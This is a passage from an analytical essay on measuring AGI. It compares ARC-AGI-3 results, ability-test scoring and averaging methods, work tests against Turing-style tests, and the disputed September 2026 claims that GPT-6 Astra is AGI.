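With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the models understood how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even after they could win.

The score counts only actions, however, so a machine can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. Astra's best run in September cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed. This difference in cost matters little under Chollet's definition, which emphasizes how much experience a system needs, but it would matter to an employer.

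The human standard is also less demanding than it sounds. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but to include a game it required only that at least two of the ten people who tried it complete every level, so one person who played them all would probably fail some.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September. It first said so before any machine had done well, so it was not moving the goalposts. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks. ARC Prize describes the series as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. But a machine that scores 100% may still be far from AGI, and nobody knows how far, so a score of 50% does not mean that a machine is halfway there.

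The test works better as a filter. The low scores in March showed that models lacked something many people have, whatever else they could do. The high scores in November show that they no longer lack it, at least in games like these. Each new test in the series can only reveal another gap or fail to reveal one, so the best evidence for AGI would be that nobody could devise a test that ordinary people pass and the machine fails. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of machines improving themselves. Most people could not do well on those, so failing them would not show that a machine was below the human level.

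A system may also have been prepared specially for the test. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a system that runs offline and scored 72.56%. If a system built for the competition can do that well on hidden games, success does not require a model that can also write a legal brief. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching people's efficiency does not establish which ability produced the performance. The results of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are much more convincing as evidence of general intelligence because those models can also do many other things.

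### Ten abilities and one score

Another approach is to test many abilities instead of looking for one task that reveals general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus, one of the paper's many co-authors, prefers this definition to economic ones. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence and scores each out of ten, so a machine that scored 100 would be an AGI.

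| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the questions are easy for people, such as what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. Others ask for the gist of a story heard earlier or test whether the system keeps following a user's preferences over time. Both models scored zero for storing memories, meaning that neither could reliably learn something in one session and retain it for later ones. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the totals don't show how current systems would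 do.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and decline to measure economic value. They want to identify "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they say that the score does not directly predict automation. Their test would therefore give full credit to the retired mathematician whom nobody pays, and a machine would earn no points for being profitable. But an employer could not tell from a score of 57 points whether a system could do a particular job, and the test does not show that its ten abilities are the ones that let a machine handle unfamiliar work.

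Anyone can also give the test by hand, using whatever examples they think suitable instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two testers could give the same system different scores.

### What an average hides

A total score can hide a serious gap in a system's abilities. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) compares two hypothetical systems, one that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories, and another that scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. Each earns nine points from its two scores. But the slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, while the one that can't store memories can never build on its experience.

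Reynolds proposes thinking of intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a term from the philosophy of science for a group of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. The usual example is a biological species. Its members share many features because they share ancestors, breed with one another and live in similar conditions, though there may be no single feature that every member must have. On this account, general intelligence consists of abilities and the processes that maintain them. For instance, when stress impairs people's working memory, they can compensate by concentrating on fewer things or relying more on what they already know.

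A test given once cannot detect such processes. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, its first score exaggerated its ability. Reynolds therefore suggests repeating the tests after delays and under changed conditions. Testers would record whether the system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses, whether it retains, without outside help, what they taught it, and whether it corrects its mistakes over several attempts. These measures would also be useful in work tests, since an employer needs a system that can still do a task days after learning it.

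Reynolds's proposal for unequal weights is less successful. His illustrative weights, based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with the *g* factor in people, include 14% for reasoning, 7% for storing memories and 6% for speed. Applied to the scores in the table, they would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64. The complaint was that the total hides GPT-5's inability to store memories, but the new weights hide it further by giving that ability less importance. The *g* factor is a poor guide here because nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories.

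The gap becomes visible only if a high score in one ability cannot make up for a low score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages with this property:

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the *n* abilities, and *p* controls how much a weak one counts against the system. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. A system that scores 90 and 10 on two abilities gets 50, 30 and 18 on these three averages, while one that scores 50 on both gets 50 each time. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score then falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the original total.)

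The new numbers depend on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one part in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1%, which would still mean almost no ability to store memories, would give about 39%. Any single number for such an uneven system depends as much on the method of averaging as on the system, so publishing the ten scores is better.

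### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's framework gives no total score. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties, such as perception, learning, attention and metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking), and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system several private tasks for each faculty. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Testers would record speed separately rather than count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware.

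In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different scheme, Levels of AGI. It has six levels, from "No AI" through "Emerging," "Competent," "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman," and rates narrow and general systems separately. According to Scientific American, ChatGPT and a few other language models qualified as "emerging AGI" because they equaled or slightly surpassed an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. But the scheme did not specify which tasks to use, how many a general system had to do or how to measure people's skill for comparison. It therefore named possible results but, unlike the newer framework, did not describe how to obtain them.

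This approach is still only a plan. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how weakness in a particular faculty affects performance in practice, so the profiles have no established criterion validity. They still recommend testing systems intended for use at work on the work itself.

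They write that a system which lagged behind people in even one faculty could not match the generality of human intelligence. If "behind" means below the median, most people would fail this standard too. Only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten faculties if the faculties were unrelated, and about one in eleven if every pair correlated at 0.5. A fairer standard would require the system's weakest faculties to be no weaker than an ordinary adult's weakest faculties. Testers could work out how weak those are from the same human data.

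### Are people general?

Most of these measures treat people as the model of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that this is a mistake. They say people are good at what their ancestors needed to survive and cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Programs that are not especially hard to write play much better than he does.

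Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to an earlier version of this argument. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no real brain has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

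Chollet agrees about the facts. People fit shapes together well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but would not survive long on Venus. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general in a limited sense, while Goldfeder and colleagues call a limited generality a contradiction in terms. But a general store does not have to sell everything, and general intelligence likewise requires a wide range of problems, not every possible one.

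Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that no finite system could do well in all computable environments. This makes a perfect universal intelligence score a poor goal for engineers, but the scale can still rank systems, since a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. The theorem assumes that every problem counts equally, but Legg and Hutter deliberately give simple problems more weight.

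As an alternative to AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important they can do, and could also do useful things they cannot. They would measure it mainly by how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's view. Unlike definitions based on performance, this approach lets testers sample unfamiliar tasks instead of trying to cover every job. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize OpenAI's definition for requiring tests on an ever-growing set of tasks, but under that definition testers can at least choose tasks by whether anyone would pay for the work.

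## Do work tests, Turing-style tests and ability tests agree?

A blind work test such as GDPval is a kind of Turing-style test. As in Turing's imitation game, a judge compares a machine with a person without knowing which is which, but the judge decides which piece of work is better rather than which player is human. The machine passes if the judge considers its work as good as the person's.

| | Imitation game | Work tests |
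|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Usually students or other amateurs | People from the same occupation (GDPval), or people taking a client's point of view (Remote Labor Index) |
| Which human the machine faces | Another participant | An experienced professional |
| Whether the judge is blind | Yes | Yes on GDPval, though style sometimes gives the machine away |
| What counts as a pass | The judge picks the machine about as often as the person | The work is at least as good as the professional's |
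| How developers can game it | Slang, typing errors, an evasive character | Training on similar tasks, or polish that hides faults |
| Cost | A few minutes of an amateur's time per game | Over an hour of an expert's time per comparison on GDPval |
| Ability above the human level | Counts against the machine if it shows | Raises the score until the machine wins every time |

Work tests take much more human time than Turing-style tests because professionals must do the same tasks as the model and experts must judge the results. Jones and Bergen's 1,023 games, at five minutes each, took no more than about 85 hours. For GDPval, professionals spent about 1,500 hours on the 220 scored tasks, and comparing one model's work with theirs once per task takes more than 220 further hours of expert time.

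Superhuman ability reveals a machine in the imitation game but is useful to an employer, so work tests are better suited to measuring it. But GDPval, which compares a machine's work with a professional's, records only whether the machine's work was better, not by how much. A report slightly better than the professional's counts the same as one that a team of ten could not have written, and once a machine wins every comparison, a better machine cannot score higher.

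In both kinds of test, poor judges help a weak machine. Suppose judges compare the two properly in a share *d* of cases and guess in the rest, and the machine deserves to win a share *w*. It will actually win

*dw* + (1 − *d*)/2

A machine that deserves to win 20% of the time scores 20% with perfect judges, 35% with judges who guess half the time, and 50% with judges who always guess. Hayes and Ford complained that Turing's test succeeds when the judge fails to find a difference, and the same is true of any blind comparison in which 50% means equality. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, which judges recognized in most games. A work test could similarly include deliberately careless work. The Remote Labor Index is less vulnerable to guessing, because judges who guessed would pass about half the projects, and the actual judges passed very few.

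### Would blind hiring fix the Turing test?

In Ben Mann's economic Turing test, an employer decides whether to hire a worker who may be a machine. This test avoids several weaknesses of the imitation game because the employer sees months of work and loses money by choosing badly.

But the machine still has to pretend to be human, and for much longer. It would need a plausible work history, a face for video calls and answers when colleagues asked about its weekend. As in the imitation game, it could also fail by being too good at the task. It would have to work slowly, because a bookkeeper who finished the month's accounts in ten minutes would arouse suspicion.

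The organizers could avoid the disguise by hiding only the source of the finished work. An intermediary would collect work from people and machines, remove names and delivery times, and pass it to the employer. This would resemble GDPval spread over several weeks. But it would leave out meetings and handovers, and Imas and colleagues think AI is especially weak at that kind of coordination. Ng's test keeps the interaction by letting the judge know which worker is the machine, but the judge may then be prejudiced for or against it.

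Any version also needs a human comparison group, because employers let some human recruits go after a trial. If employers kept 50% of the machines, the machines would have done worse than the people in a trial where employers kept 80% of the people, but better in one where they kept only 40%.

### Verdicts on the same systems

Few models have taken every kind of test. The table gives results for some that have taken at least two.

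| Model | Imitation game | Work tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 59% of 15-minute games, with persona | GDPval 39%, Remote Labor Index 1.7% | 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February–March 2026) | — | Remote Labor Index 4.2% | ARC-AGI-3 0.5%, standard harness |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | — | Remote Labor Index 6.3% | 10.6% of visual puzzles |
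| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | — | Remote Labor Index 15.8% | 3.5% of visual puzzles |
| GPT-6 Astra (September–October 2026) | — | Epoch's own work 65% | ARC-AGI-3 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with the Provider Adapter |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | — | Epoch's own work 82%, GDPx 16.4% | ARC-AGI-3 79% standard, 97.7% best; Humanity's First Exam 74% of families |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | — | Epoch's own work 65%, GDPx 19.3% | ARC-AGI-3 70.3% standard, 100% best; Humanity's First Exam 92% of families |

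GPT-5 seemed more human than a real person in the imitation game, lost most of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval, and completed almost no freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. These results don't contradict each other, because the percentages are relative to different standards and don't measure progress towards AGI on a common scale. A score of 50% means equality with a person in the imitation game and rough equality with professionals on GDPval. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, 100% means matching a well-educated adult. A versatile person might score below 10% on the Remote Labor Index, because its projects come from 23 kinds of specialist.

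The tests agree more about which models are best, at least across generations. The models of late 2026 beat those of 2025 on nearly everything. This agreement is weak evidence that the tests measure the same thing, because developers improve their models in many ways at once.

Comparing models of about the same age is a better check, and their order often changes from test to test. In July 2026 Fable 5 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5 but solved only a third as many visual puzzles, even though much of the freelance work was visual. In November Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work but worse on GDPx and Humanity's First Exam. On ARC-AGI-3, the leader depended on the harness. These pairs of models are too few to establish how closely the abilities are related, but they show that a buyer choosing between two current models shouldn't rely on one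 kind of test.

### Matching abilities to jobs

In August 2026 Prunty and colleagues tried to connect the ability profiles of six models to the demands of work. They asked employees which of 18 general activities, such as solving problems, checking and building rapport, mattered most in their jobs. For each of their top five activities, the employees imagined building a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most and divided 100 points among those abilities. After quality checks, the researchers had answers from 410 people in six areas of work, including warehouses, offices and customer service.

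The points became weights. A model's suitability for an activity, on a logarithmic scale, is

*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

where each *c* is the model's level on one ability and each *w* is that ability's share of the points. For example, the six models averaged 2.0 for planning, 4.0 for language and 5.6 for factual knowledge. If an activity depended half on planning and a quarter on each of the others, an average model would score 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.4, or 3.4.

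In all 18 activities, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash ranked second. The order of the other four models varied by activity. GPT-4o mini, for example, ranked highest of the four in building rapport. All six models were strong in language and knowledge, so the top two led mainly because they were better at planning and combining information.

If these predictions are right, a few abilities determine how useful a model is across very different jobs, which would support using work as evidence of general ability. But the ranking is stable largely because the employees gave most of their points to the same abilities, such as planning, language and several kinds of memory, for almost every activity. That was bound to make the weighted averages similar.

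Employees may also overlook abilities that they use without thinking. They seldom chose spatial reasoning or keeping track of objects, though a warehouse worker needs both all day. Keeping track of objects was the models' weakest ability, with an average level of 0.3. A model might therefore look suitable for a job because employees didn't mention a necessary ability that it lacks.

Prunty and colleagues caution that their scores show which model fits an activity better, not how likely it is to succeed. They did not check the scores against how the models perform in real jobs. They also tested the models without the tools that companies normally add. For example, a program that kept a list of objects could make up for a model that loses track of them. Finally, the employees described what a person needs for the job, and a model may do the same work differently. A programmer may rely on planning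 where a model relies on patterns it learned from other people's code.

The researchers tested the first half of the method on artificial test-takers with known abilities. It recovered the pattern of the test-takers' strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92. But the researchers used the same assumptions to generate the artificial answers and to analyze them, so this shows only that the method works if its assumptions are true. It would be more informative to check whether the models with the best profiles for design or bookkeeping also pass the most projects of that kind on the Remote Labor Index.

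### How much work the tests cover

Work tests can disagree with one another because they sample different work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They used a language model to match more than 10,000 test tasks to fields of work and to 41 skills, such as getting information or coordinating with others. GDPval had the broadest coverage of any single benchmark, with 47.8% of the fields and 58.5% of the skills. Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the skills.

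Wang and colleagues divide occupations into 23 job families, and GDPval's 47.8% probably means that it has at least one task from 11 of them. All their percentages for fields of work are multiples of 1/23, and 47.8% is 11 out of 23. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, instead describes the figure as a share of all work activities, which would be remarkable for a test of 220 tasks. The Remote Labor Index's figure of 21.7%, or 5 out of 23, comes from only nine of its projects.

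Coverage also depends on how strictly researchers match tasks to skills. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) used the same 41 categories and found that 452 public benchmarks covered only 24 of them, because none tested the physical and managerial ones. Wang and colleagues found that less than a tenth as many benchmarks covered 35. Even the count of 24 is generous in places, since it includes 21 benchmarks for "assisting and caring for others", among them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model can answer questions about nursing without being able to look after anyone. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) designed tasks around skills that many occupations share and reported that they covered 70.1% to 95.2% of employment, depending on the skill. That may be a sensible way to choose a small set of tasks, but a machine that did them could not necessarily do 70% of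 jobs.

The benchmarks also cover some kinds of work much more heavily than others. According to the summary, they contain 8,622 examples from computing and mathematics, which employ 5.2 million Americans, and 3,186 from office and administrative support, which employs 18.2 million. Computing and mathematics therefore have about nine times as many examples per worker. Managers earn a total of $1.3 trillion a year, more than twice the total for people in computing and mathematics. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the examples involve management work.

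They attribute this mainly to convenience, because programming tasks are easier to specify and check. Developers can also train models most easily on these tasks. An average across existing benchmarks will therefore probably overstate how well AI performs at work in general. The study also found that agents did worst at finding information and dealing with other people, which the people preparing a test often do for them.

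### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. When reporters asked whether it could mark the arrival of AGI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered, "I think it might be about this model." Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* adds that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed a few days later, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang had already said so earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents. Those earlier remarks came within days of Google DeepMind's proposal for measuring AGI by people's mental faculties (Fortune, 2026).

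Both men had a financial interest in the answer, since Nvidia sells the chips that train such models and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. That doesn't make them wrong, but neither gave a definition or a test, which is a more serious problem. AGI Society, a research association, pointed out this omission in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed.

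The ARC-AGI-3 results favored Brockman and Huang most, although ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence. He was very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Failing at such things would show a gap in Astra's abilities, but people with large gaps in their abilities still have general intelligence.

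The imitation game also supported the claim, but the AGI Society's table cites results from earlier GPT models for this test. GPT-4.5 won most of its games only with a persona, so its success is weak evidence of how Astra would do. The society itself explains why evidence about one system does not automatically apply to another. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model had produced the proof and Astra had then formalized and verified it, so the society did not credit Astra with finding the proof. By the same rule, the society should not credit Astra with GPT-4.5's results in the imitation game.

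Tests of paid work gave the claim much less support, which is awkward for OpenAI because its Charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work". OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI also reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores show rapid progress, but not that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Astra also produced nothing in October that Epoch would have accepted without revision.

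Gary Marcus (2026) wanted evidence from harder and more open-ended tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called the model impressive but suspected that it would do best where a computer could check the answers. He asked whether it could do any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, and said that as far as he knew, no AI had yet done one. He also said that Huang's announcement came with "no evidence and no definitions".

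Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and then turned to tasks that look more like superintelligence. Forrester is right that some of the tasks are too hard to be a fair minimum. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on their list in December 2024, about ten months before the definition appeared, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude Astra. The definition could not settle the dispute, because in August the newest score Hendrycks and colleagues had published was still GPT-5's.

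Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, judged Astra by using it. He told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can, and nothing more, would be AGI by most definitions. Judging whether Astra is AGI requires knowing how much he can do that it can't.

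Financial markets offered another economic measure. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that investors hardly reacted, and that economists would expect approaching explosive growth to affect real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect large profits want to borrow, so both should push rates up. But investors might believe a machine is intelligent and still expect regulation or a shortage of electricity to limit growth. Calm markets are therefore better evidence about expected usefulness than about intelligence.

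### Scoring the definitions

The September dispute was partly about which definition to use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published that June, had proposed a way to compare definitions. It rates each one as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it states how much autonomy a machine needs, whether it specifies which humans or other standard to compare the machine with, and whether its results stay comparable over time.

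| Type of definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at selected tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human ability tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
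| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The Charter gets "partial" throughout because it suggests an answer to each question but doesn't specify one. For example, it compares machines with human workers but leaves out which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed and what it may cost. Replacing a worker suggests some autonomy, but the Charter doesn't say how much. It also doesn't say whether the standard changes when people's jobs change.

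The paper also considers the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. That claim holds only under the first type of definition, which lets its supporters choose the tasks. Under the economic definition, the result is "indeterminate" without evidence that machines can replace workers across the economy.

One person made these ratings, and nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. The economic rating also depends on using the Charter as the example. The definitions in Katja Grace's survey are more specific and might have earned a higher rating for clarity. A test such as the Remote Labor Index is more precise still, because it specifies the projects and includes the freelancer's work for comparison.

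Some of the evidence is also out of date. The paper rejected the claim under Chollet's definition partly because the best entry in a 2025 competition had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, though without the competition's limits on computing. The conclusion about economic usefulness has changed less, because no test yet covers enough of the economy to show whether machines can do most valuable work.

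The paper does not rate the imitation game. By the paper's criteria, the game would probably do well on testability once the organizers fixed how long it lasts and who judges it. It would do worse on breadth, because judges may ask about only one topic, such as the weather, and on stability, because people get better at recognizing machines or get used to talking to them.

The paper also covers who wrote each definition, who benefits from the result, who certifies it and who can change the rules, but it does not rate the answers. OpenAI wrote the Charter and can revise it by a procedure it has not disclosed.
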